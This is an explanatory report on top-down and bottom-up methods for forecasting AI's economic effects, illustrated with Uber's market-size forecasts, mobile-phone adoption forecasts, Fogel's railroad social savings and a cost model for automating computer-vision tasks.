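# Top-down and bottom-up methods for forecasting the economic impact of advanced AI

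## The two methods and the quantities they predict

Economists, banks, consultancies and companies use two methods to forecast how a new technology will affect the economy. A top-down forecast starts from an aggregate, such as the size of a market, the growth trend of gross domestic product (GDP) or the effect of an earlier technology, and extends or divides it. A bottom-up forecast starts from individual tasks or uses, estimates cost and adoption for each, and adds them up. Forecasters have applied both methods to generative AI, the kind of artificial intelligence that produces text, images and computer code, and to the more capable systems that may follow it. Their results differ widely, partly because of the methods and partly because forecasts of "the economic impact of AI" often predict different quantities.

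### Top-down and bottom-up

Analysts routinely use the top-down method to forecast a company's revenue. The Corporate Finance Institute's *Top-Down Forecasting*, a lesson for financial analysts, forecasts Amazon's revenue by multiplying the size of each market by the share the company might hold by the end of 2028: 20 percent of global e-commerce, 10 percent of advertising, and 21 percent of cloud computing. A bottom-up forecast of the same revenue would begin with the number of customers and how much they buy.

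Stanford University's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Market Sizing Example* (2022) shows how a team estimated the US market for dry mouth treatments both ways. For the top-down estimate, the team started with a population of 325.7 million and used prevalence studies to calculate that 33.4 million people have the condition. It kept the third with moderate to severe symptoms, then the 39 percent of that group who seek treatment, and multiplied the remaining 4.3 million patients by $500 a year to get $2.1 billion. For the bottom-up estimate, the team multiplied the yearly cost of each treatment on sale by its number of users and got a total of $206 million.

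Spending per patient is similar in the two estimates, at $500 in the first and about $470 in the second. Nearly all of the tenfold gap comes from the number of patients, since the existing treatments had only about 440,000 users. Stanford University interprets the small figure as the market for today's treatments and the large one as the potential market for a better treatment. Each estimate also has a weakness that recurs in technology forecasts. The team took the 39 percent from a study of patients with a mean age of 64 and applied it to people as young as 19. The bottom-up estimate omits any use that nobody has listed yet.

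Many published forecasts mix the two methods, and it is rarely clear how from the headline number alone. The consultancy McKinsey puts the potential of generative AI at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. This estimate is bottom-up in form, though it looks top-down when quoted alone. McKinsey's *AI could increase corporate profits by $4.4 trillion a year* traces the total to 63 use cases, including customer support, marketing copy and software code.

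Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs combined the two methods more thoroughly in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They based the size of their forecast on task exposure, the share of work that a technology could do or speed up. Using a US database of the tasks in more than 900 occupations, they judged that AI could automate a quarter of current work. For the timing, they used the electric motor and the personal computer as precedents. The productivity booms that followed these technologies began about twenty years after the invention, when roughly half of businesses had adopted it.

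Energy and climate modellers use "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently, so a reader has to check what each source means by them. For these modellers, a top-down model covers the whole economy, and a bottom-up model is an engineering model of particular technologies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, explains the difference in *Top-down and Bottom-up Models*. Economy-wide models include the feedbacks between energy and other sectors, which early engineering models left out in order to describe the technologies closely. By that usage, an AI forecast that starts from tasks and then traces the effects from industry to industry would be partly top-down.

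Bottom-up engineering models tended to produce lower cost estimates for emission cuts than top-down, economy-wide models, and sometimes showed that the cuts would save money. The IPCC's *Technological change in climate policy scenarios* (2007) attributes this disagreement less to method than to assumptions about the cost and availability of clean technologies. Modellers have since built hybrids of the two methods. In *Annex III*, the methods appendix to a later IPCC report, Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues (2022) warn that modelling communities still understand the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" differently, "which can be misleading". Bottom-up models gave the more optimistic estimates in climate policy and the smaller number for dry mouth, so the label alone does not show which way a forecast leans.

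### Seven quantities that forecasts confuse

A hypothetical example shows how the quantities differ. A self-contained town spends $1 million a year, including $10,000 on 1,000 pages of translation at $10 a page. A machine then cuts the cost and price of translation to $1 a page, and the townspeople buy 4,000 pages a year. They spend the $6,000 they save on other goods and services, whose prices stay the same. The people and equipment no longer needed for translation produce the extra goods and services.

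| Quantity | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the sellers | Money that buyers pay for translation | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Quantity used | Pages | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Real output of translation | Pages at a fixed price of $10 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) in translation | Pages per $10 of labour and capital combined | 1 | 10 |
| Nominal GDP | Money spent on all final goods and services | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
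| Real GDP | The same without the price changes (before = 100) | 100 | about 102 |
| Consumer surplus from translation | Value to buyers beyond what they pay | – | $22,500 more |

Revenue falls by 60 percent, nominal GDP does not change, and every other measure rises. One forecaster could correctly predict that the industry will shrink while another correctly predicts that it will grow fourfold, because they are forecasting different quantities.

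TFP rises tenfold in translation but only about 2 percent in the town as a whole, because translation was 1 percent of what the town bought. Buyers save $9 on each of the 1,000 pages they would have bought anyway. The other 3,000 pages go to people who valued a page at between $1 and $10. If they gain $4.50 a page on average, consumer surplus rises by $22,500 in total. No seller receives that money, and it doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

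The change in revenue depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. The town's elasticity is about 0.6. If people had wanted 20,000 pages, the elasticity would have been about 1.3 and revenue would have doubled to $20,000, with the same machine at the same price.

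A second elasticity, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily the economy replaces one task or input with another when their relative prices change. Suppose a law firm needs a translated contract and a lawyer to vouch for it. Cheaper machine translation does not replace the lawyer, so the two are complements, with an elasticity below one, and a growing share of the firm's costs goes to the lawyer. If the machine could also vouch for the translation, the elasticity would be above one and the machine's share of costs would grow instead.

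Published AI forecasts switch between these quantities. The article on the 63 use cases expresses the $4.4 trillion as value equivalent to corporate profits, while McKinsey's *Superagency in the workplace* describes the same figure as "added productivity growth potential". These claims differ because productivity can rise without profits rising if competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers.

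TFP causes a similar problem, because a gain in TFP usually leads companies to invest more, which makes output per worker rise by more than TFP did. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises the assumptions behind more than a dozen forecasts. It lists a 2024 OECD forecast both as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year of TFP growth and as 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. The Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year for a decade, and in its model, this raised GDP by almost 30 percent.

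Confusing labour productivity with TFP can make forecasts seem to disagree more than they do. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used both methods. By analogy with electricity and computing, they expected AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. By adding up tasks, they estimated that it would add 0.68 points a year to TFP growth. Cunningham lists a multiplier of about 1.5 for converting TFP growth into labour productivity growth, which would raise 0.68 to about 1.0, inside the range from the historical analogy.

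### Nominal and real values

Nominal values measure money spent. Real values are adjusted for price changes, so they track quantity. The adjustment usually removes inflation. The US price level rose about sevenfold between 1960 and 2020, and OpenStax's *Adjusting Nominal Values to Real Values* explains that much of the growth in nominal GDP over those years came from higher prices rather than more output. When a technology gets cheaper, the adjustment works in the other direction, because nominal figures understate the growth in quantity.

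When a price falls sharply, the size of the adjustment depends on which prices the statistician holds fixed. The town's real GDP rises by 3.6 percent if the statistician values the pages at the old price of $10, and by 0.9 percent at the new price of $1. US statisticians use a Fisher index, which takes the geometric mean of the two and gives the 2 percent in the table. The choice hardly matters for most goods, because their prices move slowly, but AI prices change fast enough for it to matter.

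*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates how much nominal and real value can diverge. It treats the data centres and AI laboratories of the United States as an island that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services, and calculates the island's GDP. Nominal GDP grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, or about 145 percent a year, while real GDP grew by about 2,600 percent a year. The gap is mainly due to the falling price of inference (running a trained model to answer requests). For a given level of performance, that price fell by about 94 percent a year, so a dollar bought sixteen times as much as it had a year before.

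At 2023 prices, the island's output in 2025 is $31 trillion, more than the entire US GDP of 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices, so the figure does not measure AI's share of the economy. The price series also depends on benchmark tests, and Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. As an upper bound, they calculate that the improvements would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all of them had reached final products.

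Headline GDP shows little of this. Official price indices do not fully reflect such rapid gains in quality. Companies buy much of the AI as an input to other products, and GDP counts only the final product. Many people pay nothing for the chatbots they use, so there is no sale to record.

Consumer surplus includes the value of free use. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for an amount drawn at random from seven options between $1 and $500. They estimated an average value of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. Chatbot companies earned an estimated $14.2 billion from consumers worldwide in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the surplus, reports that a later survey put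 it at $183 billion in July 2026.

The $172 billion estimate is rough, partly because the offers were hypothetical. The median user would have accepted about $11, so a minority who value chatbots highly account for most of the total. Another 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, the most the calculation allows for any user. Even if the estimate is off by a factor of two or three, the surplus is still well above the revenue, so we should not expect a forecast of AI companies' sales to match a forecast of AI's benefit to the public.

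### Level and growth rate

A level forecast gives how much larger the economy will be at some date than it would have been without the technology. A growth forecast gives how much faster it will grow each year until then. Dividing the level effect by the number of years gives about the extra growth per year. Aghion and Bunel's task sum, for example, comes to 6.8 percent over ten years, which they report as 0.68 percentage points a year. That is more than France's underlying productivity growth, which they put at only 0.5 percent a year.

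The Goldman Sachs report became known for two numbers, a 7 percent increase in the level of global GDP and an extra 1.5 points a year of US labour productivity growth. These do not match, since 1.5 points a year compounds to about 16 percent over ten years. The difference between US and global coverage explains little of the gap, because Hatzius and colleagues estimate a boost of 1.4 points across all the countries they cover. They do not show how they get from that figure to 7 percent. They do show that the yearly boost depends on the adoption period, falling to about half if the same gains take twenty years to arrive and to a third if they take thirty.

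A growth rate also doesn't specify how long the faster growth lasts. Aghion and Bunel expect the boost from automating existing production to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. If AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, they argue, growth could stay higher permanently. A 2023 scenario by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek includes both effects, with a one-off gain of 18 percent spread over ten years and an extra percentage point of growth a year with no end date. Cunningham's table of forecasts lists this scenario as 2.8 points a year, which is right for the first decade but too high for the second.

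The forecasts in the same table range from 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year, in a 2024 paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to growth of about 30 percent a year, in a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI. Converting between TFP, labour productivity and GDP changes a forecast by a factor of about two, so it doesn't explain most of the roughly four-hundredfold gap.

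## Market-size extrapolation: how it works and how its forecasts turned out

Market-size extrapolation is a top-down method of forecasting revenue. A forecaster measures what buyers spend on a product today, assumes a growth rate, and multiplies the projected spending by the share that a company or technology might win. The Amazon forecast described earlier has this form. The method is appealing largely because it needs little data. But over a decade a new technology can change the market the forecaster measured. When this has happened, some well-documented forecasts have missed by a factor of four or more.

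### The procedure and what it holds fixed

The calculation has three inputs: present spending in the market (M), its yearly growth rate (g) and the share (s). Revenue after T years is

revenue = M × (1 + g)^T × s

The forecaster first chooses the market by deciding which products and buyers to count, then takes present spending from industry statistics or company accounts. The growth rate usually comes from the past trend or from an S-curve fitted to sales so far. The share is a judgement, often based on comparison with companies in similar markets.

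These choices hold constant things that a new technology may change. People who buy nothing today don't count towards the market, even if many would buy at a lower price. Spending is price times quantity, so extending its trend assumes that both will keep moving about as they did before. Present spending also excludes uses that don't exist yet.

In the example of the town with the translation machine, a forecaster could have taken the $10,000 translation market before the machine arrived, assumed growth of 3 percent a year, and predicted sales of about $13,400 in ten years. After the price cut, sales came to $4,000 or $20,000, depending on the price elasticity of demand, so the forecast was either too high or too low. The forecaster could not have told from past spending which to expect.

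A forecaster can allow for new buyers by raising the growth rate, but the higher rate is then a guess about demand that the market data don't support.

### Fitting an S-curve to early sales

No product can keep growing at a constant rate, so forecasters often use an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off at a ceiling. A common version is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

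N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the date when N reaches half of the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − N/K), where N/K is the fraction of the ceiling already reached. While that fraction is small, the growth rate is close to r whether the ceiling is ten million users or a hundred million.

The table compares two such products. Both start with 100,000 users and grow by 47 percent a year at first. Byrne and Corrado (2015) give that figure as the average yearly growth in US mobile phone subscribers before the early 2000s.

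| Years since start | Users if the ceiling is 10 million | Users if the ceiling is 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 million | 0.10 million |
| 5 | 0.65 million | 0.68 million |
| 10 | 3.2 million | 4.5 million |
| 15 | 7.7 million | 24.5 million |
| 20 | 9.6 million | 69.0 million |

After five years the two curves differ by only 5 percent, although one will level off ten times as high as the other. Growth has slowed from 47 to about 43 percent a year on the curve with the low ceiling and has barely slowed on the other. Real sales are too erratic for anyone to detect such a difference. Growth in US mobile subscribers, for example, fell to 32 percent in 1992 and was back at 46 percent in 1993. The forecaster also has to estimate r from the same few years of data, and a slightly lower r on the curve with the high ceiling would close most of the remaining gap.

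Forecasters can estimate the ceiling from the data only once growth has clearly slowed, when much of the uncertainty has gone anyway. Before then, they have to set it by judging how many people could ever want the product. This is the same judgment as choosing the market, but the fitted curve can make it look like a result of the data.

### The Uber dispute

In June 2014, investors put $1.2 billion into the ride-hailing company Uber at a valuation of $17 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, argued in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* that the company was worth about $5.9 billion. He published his assumptions and later revised them in public, so his forecast is unusually easy to check.

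Damodaran chose the global market for taxis and limousines. Taxi revenue is hard to track because many taxis take cash, so he added up estimates of $20 billion to $25 billion for Tokyo, $14 billion for the United Kingdom and $11 billion for the United States. He guessed another $50 billion for the rest of the world, which brought the total to about $100 billion. One reader commented that London could hardly have a larger taxi market than the whole United States.

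Taxi spending in the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom had been growing by 2 to 3 percent a year. Damodaran assumed 6 percent, partly because many cities in Asia and Latin America had too few taxis and partly because services like Uber would attract new passengers. He put the market at $183 billion in 2024, although his spreadsheet shows $179 billion, which is the correct result of 6 percent annual growth. He gave Uber a 10 percent share, which he considered optimistic given city regulations and competitors.

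Those assumptions gave Uber $17.9 billion in fares in 2024. Damodaran expected it to keep 20 percent of fares as revenue, or $3.6 billion, and to turn 40 percent of that revenue into operating profit, or $1.4 billion. He also calculated that, with his other assumptions unchanged, the investors' price would be justified only if the market were about $300 billion instead of $100 billion, or if Uber's share were at least 20 percent. He thought this unlikely.

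Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber and a member of its board, replied in July on his blog, Above the Crowd. He objected that the historical size of the taxi market was the wrong base, because a better and cheaper service would enlarge the market. Damodaran had allowed for some of this in his growth rate, but not much. As more passengers and drivers join, Gurley argued, drivers spend less time waiting, so Uber can cut fares without reducing what drivers earn. Lower fares then attract more passengers. He asserted that demand responds strongly to price, but gave no estimate of the elasticity.

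Gurley also listed uses that taxis had hardly served. People in suburbs could get a car within ten minutes. Couples could drink wine when they went out to dinner, parents could send children to activities, and business travellers could do without a rental car. Some households might give up a second car, or all their cars.

Gurley's best evidence came from San Francisco, where Uber had started. From early research, the founders had estimated that the city spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines. By June 2014, according to Uber's chief executive, the company's sales there were "a very healthy multiple" of that. Gurley inferred that the city's market was already about three times its old size and still growing. This showed that spending could far exceed the old total, but San Francisco was Uber's most mature city and may have been unusually receptive, so it was weak evidence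 for the rest of the world.

To get a global figure, Gurley assumed that car services would grow to three to six times Damodaran's $100 billion. He then estimated that car ownership costs $6 trillion a year (a billion cars at $6,000 each) and assumed that services like Uber could replace 2.5 to 12.5 percent of it. The two parts total $450 billion to about $1.3 trillion.

Gurley became known for claiming that Damodaran's assumptions might be off by a factor of 25. That factor applies to Uber's sales, which Gurley thought could reach $250 billion, though he gave no date, instead of $10 billion (10 percent of the 2014 market). The market itself grew 4.5-fold to 13-fold in his scenarios. To reach $250 billion, Uber would need 56 percent of the smallest market he considered, or about 20 percent of the market in the scenario he thought more likely.

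Gurley's estimate is still a market size multiplied by a share. Unlike Damodaran, he chose the market by going through possible uses and asking what a cheaper service would replace, which is how a bottom-up forecast starts. But he had no data on how many car owners would switch, so his share of 2.5 to 12.5 percent was as much a guess as Damodaran's $50 billion for the rest of the world.

Damodaran (2014), in *Possible, Plausible and Probable*, granted that Gurley knew far more about Uber but kept his own forecast. He wrote that insiders find it hard not to believe the best of their company, that investors grow attached to their own story about it, and that people often learn the wrong lessons from past successes. He also questioned Gurley's main assumptions about the size of the market and Uber's share of it. Many opportunities that look possible never materialise, he warned. He thought Uber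 could possibly replace car ownership, but this was so uncertain that he added only $2 billion to $3 billion to the company's value for it. Gurley had also argued that Uber would dominate because each extra user improves the service for the others. Damodaran answered that this happens mostly within a city, since having many drivers in New York does little for a passenger in Miami, and that different companies might therefore win different cities.

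By September 2015, leaked figures put Uber's yearly billings above $10 billion, already more than half of what Damodaran had forecast for 2024. In *The Uber Phenomenon*, he replaced the taxi market with a $230 billion logistics market and assumed that Uber would help to double it, on top of its normal growth. He raised Uber's market share to 25 percent. But he cut the share of billings it would keep to 15 percent and its operating margin to 25 percent, because he expected higher costs as companies competed for drivers and might have to treat them partly as employees. His estimate of the company's value rose to $23.4 billion.

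### How the Uber forecasts compare with 2024

Uber reported gross bookings of $162.8 billion for 2024. This is the total that customers pay before drivers and restaurants take their share. In the first quarter, rides brought in $18.7 billion and delivery $17.7 billion. In the fourth quarter, rides brought in $22.8 billion, delivery $20.1 billion and freight $1.3 billion. The average of the two quarters suggests that rides brought in about $83 billion over the year.

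The table compares these results with the forecasts. It includes a version of Gurley's argument that Damodaran ran through his own spreadsheet, assuming a $300 billion market growing 3 percent a year and a 40 percent share for Uber. All figures are nominal.

| | Bookings in 2024 | Revenue in 2024 | Operating profit in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damodaran, June 2014 | $17.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $1.4 billion |
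| Gurley's argument in Damodaran's spreadsheet | about $161 billion | about $32 billion | – |
| Damodaran, September 2015 | $128.6 billion | $19.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Uber's results, all services | $162.8 billion | $44.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Uber's results, rides only | about $83 billion | – | – |

For rides, the original forecast was too low by a factor of more than four. The spreadsheet version of Gurley's argument comes close to Uber's actual result only by coincidence. It covers only the car service, which brought in about half of the predicted amount. Delivery made up most of the difference, and Gurley had explicitly left new services out of his estimate. Uber's rides in 2024 came to only a third of the $250 billion he had thought possible, but he gave no date, so the figure can't strictly be wrong.

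The 2015 revision came within about 21 percent of total bookings, which are the fairer comparison because Damodaran had by then widened his definition of the market to include logistics. He also had another year of rapid growth to draw on.

Uber's accounts alone can't show whether the 2014 forecast was wrong about the size of the market or about Uber's share of it. The $83 billion is almost half of the taxi and limousine market that Damodaran had forecast for 2024. Uber could have reached it by taking almost half of a market that size, or a smaller share of a much larger one. In *Insights on VC Pricing*, Damodaran (2019) blamed his estimate of the market, calling his first definition "far too cramped" and accepting that Uber's prices and convenience had brought in new customers.

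Damodaran's 2014 forecast of Uber's profit was much closer than his forecast of its revenue. Revenue in 2024 was twelve times what he had predicted, but operating profit was only twice his forecast, because the operating margin was about 6 percent instead of the 40 percent he expected. His 2015 forecast also put revenue too low, at less than half the actual figure, but it put profit too high. A forecast can therefore be badly wrong about how much people will use a service and roughly right about how much its owner will earn, or the other way round.

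Damodaran also changed his method in April 2019, shortly before Uber went public. In *Uber*, he wrote that uncertainty about the total market made him uneasy with his top-down valuation, so he added a second one that started from a single rider. He estimated the cash that an existing rider would bring in over the years, did the same for new riders after subtracting the cost of attracting them, and deducted the company's overheads. This bottom-up valuation needs no figure for the total market, but it does need forecasts of how many riders will join and how often they will travel. Small changes in those forecasts changed the value greatly. If existing riders used Uber much more, the value could exceed $100 billion.

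### Mobile phone forecasts

Gurley supported his case with a famous story about mobile phones. In 1980, AT&T reportedly asked McKinsey how many Americans would subscribe to a mobile service by 2000. The forecast was 900,000, and the actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many. Retellings differ on whether McKinsey or AT&T's own Bell Labs made the forecast, and they leave out how it was calculated, so the story is poor evidence about any particular method.

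*15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), a retrospective in the trade newspaper RCR Wireless, reports that when commercial cellular service began in October 1983, many forecasters assumed only 1 or 2 percent of people would ever subscribe. They predicted fewer than a million subscribers by 1990, but the industry passed a million in less than four years.

By the tenth anniversary in 1993 there were more than 13 million subscribers, and analysts joked about the early forecasts. Their own forecasts were also far too low. They expected the market to reach 25 million subscribers by 1997, and 13 to 19 percent of people in the leading cities to subscribe by 2004. By February 1999 the country already had more than 60 million subscribers, about 22 percent of its whole population.

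The early forecasters were mostly thinking of a telephone installed in a car. Portable phones were rare in 1985, and an executive at a Canadian operator recalled one "the size and shape of a very large lunch bucket" that cost $2,500. Phones then became smaller and people found uses for them outside cars, so a ceiling based on the early product was soon out of date. The forecasters of 1993 had ten years of data and knew about the earlier mistake, yet they still set the ceiling too low. As the S-curve example shows, they could not have worked out the ceiling from ten years of rapid growth.

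RCR Wireless doesn't name the forecasters or say how it chose them, and people celebrating an industry's success have a reason to remember the pessimists. The article is good evidence that such forecasts existed and were badly wrong, but weaker evidence that they were typical.

### Forecasts that were too high

Uber went to the other extreme in its 2019 prospectus, putting its market at $5.7 trillion by adding up all spending on passenger vehicles and public transport in 175 countries. Its rides in 2024 amounted to about 1.5 percent of that. Damodaran thought such a definition "makes a mockery of the concept". A market that broad includes every possible customer, but it is little help in forecasting revenue, because it is easy to imagine a company capturing either 1 percent or 10 percent of it.

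Companies can also overestimate their share of a market. *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (Damodaran, 2019) describes how this happens in a new market. Each founder and investor expects to win a large part of it, and few allow for the others who expect the same. Any one forecast may be reasonable, but together they add up to more than the market.

Internet retail in 1999 was such a case. An index of a hundred young internet companies reached a value of $2.9 trillion in early 2000, although most were losing money. More than two-thirds of the online retailers then listed on the stock market failed. Amazon lost 90 percent of its value but survived. Investors correctly expected people to buy a great deal online, but misjudged which companies would benefit and how soon.

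Cannabis forecasts came closer to a pure market-size error. In October 2018, as Canada legalised recreational use, the more conservative forecasters expected worldwide sales to triple to $70 billion by 2024, and the boldest expected nearly $150 billion. Within about a year, cannabis companies' shares had lost more than half their value. Damodaran thought investors had overlooked new competitors and the illegal sellers who kept their customers. The fall in share prices shows that investors changed their minds, but it doesn't measure sales in 2024.

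Damodaran's third case, online advertising, did not turn out as he expected. In August 2015 he used the share prices of advertising companies to calculate the revenue each would need in 2025 to justify its price. These revenues totaled $523 billion. He estimated that even on optimistic assumptions, the whole online advertising market would be only $466 billion that year, and concluded that investors were overpaying for the group.

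The addition was a sensible test, but it depended on his estimate of the market, which was another market-size extrapolation. He had projected growth in total advertising and assumed that half of it would move online. By the companies' own accounts, Google earned about $265 billion from advertising in 2024 and Facebook's parent company, Meta, about $161 billion. Together they had nearly reached his limit for the entire industry a year early. Facebook had also passed the $129 billion in revenue that he thought it would need by 2025. His was another market estimate that proved too low, and it had made optimism about these companies look excessive.

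### How often growth forecasts succeed

Famous failures are a biased sample of forecasts, because people retell large errors like the 900,000 subscribers and rarely mention a forecast that was 10 percent off. Forecasts for products that disappeared are also easy to forget, which makes underestimates look more common than they were. Finding out how well the method usually works requires collecting forecasts regardless of how accurate they proved, then counting the results.

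In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, the marketing scholar Steven Schnaars reviewed many old forecasts. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, reports his main finding that about 20 percent of them succeeded. Most had predicted success for technologies that never caught on. The usual mistake in his collection was therefore to expect too much, whereas the forecasts for Uber and mobile phones were too low.

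The 20 percent figure covers technological forecasts in general, including many that didn't use market-size extrapolation. Newspapers and magazines also prefer exciting predictions, so a collection of published forecasts probably contains too many optimistic ones. For both reasons, we can't treat 20 percent as the chance that a market-size forecast is right.

Short-range forecasts for established industries have done much better. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* checked the magazine's yearly predictions from 1978 onwards and found that 80 percent had the right direction of change for the coming year. Direction is not very hard to predict in an industry that grows most years, but the specific figures were also more accurate on average than a naive benchmark forecast in all five industries examined.

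The two results are not directly comparable, since they differ in both the kind of forecast and the horizon, but the difference between them is what one would expect from how the method works. Market-size extrapolation holds a product's buyers, prices and uses fixed. This causes little error over one year in an established industry, where they change little, but over ten years in a new industry all of them can change, so the size of today's market is a poor guide to future spending.

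## Task-level cost modelling: how it works and how its forecasts turned out

Task-level cost modelling is a bottom-up method that adds up what a machine would save on each task people do. It requires far more data than market-size extrapolation, but it can explain why a technology would spread in one company and not in another. The best-known forecasts of this kind covered only the first half of the procedure, which is assessing what machines could do, and left out what it would cost to have machines do it.

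### From a list of tasks to a total saving

Most forecasters take their list from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks. They judge which tasks the technology could do, which gives the task exposure. For each exposed task they compare the full cost of the machine with the cost of the worker. The full cost includes building the system, fitting it into the workplace and maintaining it, as well as running it. Finally, they assume how quickly companies will switch, and add up:

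saving in year t = sum over all tasks of (H − M) × Q × a(t)

H is the cost of having a person do the task once, M is the full cost of having a machine do it, Q is how often people do the task in a year, and a(t) is the share of that work that has moved to machines by year t. The model includes only tasks where M is below H.

The break-even cost is the point where M equals H. It depends heavily on scale, because a company pays to build a system once, however much work the system does. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6 percent of their time checking that ingredients haven't gone bad. A camera and a trained vision model could do this instead, saving the bakery about $14,000 a year in wages.

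Svanberg and colleagues put the engineering cost of a custom vision system at $1.77 million to build and $243,000 a year to maintain. Over a five-year life, with future costs discounted at 5 percent a year, that comes to $2.9 million before any spending on data or computing. The bakery would save about $95,000 over the same period, including benefits and other labour costs on top of wages, so that is its break-even cost. The system costs about thirty times as much. A company would need about 150 bakers to cover the engineering cost. Even with free data, free computing and a very small engineering team, it would need 38.

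The next table shows how long two bakeries would have to wait if wages stayed the same and the $2.9 million cost fell at a constant rate.

| Yearly fall in the system's cost | Years until break-even, 5 bakers | Years until break-even, 50 bakers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 32.4 | 10.5 |
| 20 percent | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| 50 percent | 4.9 | 1.6 |

A calculation at today's costs can therefore be correct and still be of little use for forecasting the next decade. Automating a task also saves little when it first breaks even, because the machine then costs nearly as much as the worker. Companies rarely switch as soon as it saves them money, so the forecaster still needs an adoption path, often an S-curve, whose speed and ceiling are as uncertain as in a market forecast.

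### Fogel's social savings

The economic historian Robert Fogel used the same arithmetic to look backwards. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads. Many historians had thought them indispensable. Fogel compared them with the next best transport, which was boats on rivers, lakes and canals, plus horse-drawn wagons to reach the water:

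social saving = (cost by the next best transport − cost by rail) × quantity carried by rail

Freight rates were often lower by water than by rail, so comparing rates alone would have shown little or no saving from railroads. The railroads' advantage came mainly from costs that the rates didn't include. Without railroads, farmers would have had to haul goods farther by wagon, and more cargo would have been lost or damaged. Merchants would also have needed larger stocks, since boats were slow and many waterways froze in winter.

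Fogel's estimate for farm products shipped between regions was about 0.6 percent of the national product of 1890. Adding shipments within regions brought it to just under 3 percent, and extending the method to all freight still gave less than 5 percent.

Fogel intended these figures as upper bounds, because he assumed that without railroads people would have shipped just as much at the higher cost. They would actually have shipped less and grown more food near the cities, which would have cost them less than paying the extra shipping cost on every ton. In the example of the town with the translation machine, Fogel's formula multiplies the $9 price difference by the 4,000 pages people buy after the price cut, which gives $36,000. Buyers gain only $22,500, because many of the extra pages are worth little more than $1 to them.

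Someone forecasting before the machine arrives knows only that people buy 1,000 pages at the old price, so the same formula gives $9,000, which is too low rather than too high. Forecasts of AI savings usually use today's quantities in the same way.

Fogel's figure is an upper bound only for the direct saving on transport. The economic historian Paul David objected in 1969 that the method leaves out indirect gains, such as lower production costs when cheap transport lets factories serve a larger market. Fogel also assumed that boats could carry the railroads' traffic without becoming more expensive per ton. If canals had become congested, the true saving would have been larger.

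### Which vision tasks are worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues ran the bakery calculation for US businesses outside farming. They searched O\*NET by hand and found 420 tasks that computer vision might do, including interpreting an X-ray but not operating the X-ray machine. These tasks made up 1.6 percent of what the businesses paid their workers.

They surveyed people who knew each job about how accurate a worker has to be, then estimated the cost of adapting an existing vision model to match. The engineering cost was the same for every task, but the cost of data and training rose steeply as the required accuracy approached perfection. Running the system cost at most about 40 cents for each hour of human work replaced.

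At the costs of the time, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks, or 0.4 percent of all pay. About 36 percent of jobs included at least one exposed task, but only 8 percent included one that the employer could profitably automate. Daron Acemoglu later used the 23 percent figure in his forecast of AI's effect on productivity.

Fixed costs explain most of the gap. A company with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9 percent of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If a single system could serve everyone in the country who does a given task, tasks accounting for 88 percent of vision pay would be worth automating. A specialist supplier could in principle reach that scale by selling the same system to many companies. Svanberg and colleagues expected this to be slow, because suppliers have to win over each customer,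 companies are reluctant to share their data, and a system trained to find broken bones may be no use for finding tumours.

The 23 percent estimate is fairly robust to changes in a single input. For example, halving the data cost or cutting engineering by 80 percent raised it to 33 percent at most. With free data, free computing and minimal engineering together, it reached 49 percent.

"Beyond AI Exposure" also projects the share of pay for vision tasks that would be worth automating if the total cost of a system fell by 10, 20 or 50 percent a year. At 50 percent, the share would reach half by 2026. At 10 percent, it would still be below half in 2042. Computing had been getting cheaper by about 22 percent a year, but engineering and data costs may not fall as fast. As computing becomes a smaller part of the total cost, further falls in its price reduce that total less.

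In the fastest scenario, companies would automate 6 to 8 percent of vision work a year at the peak. Svanberg and colleagues compared this with the 11 percent of private-sector jobs that disappeared each year before the pandemic, and concluded that the displacement would be gradual. But 8 percent of vision work is only about 0.1 percent of all pay, so the result is reassuring about computer vision without showing that displacement from AI as a whole would be gradual.

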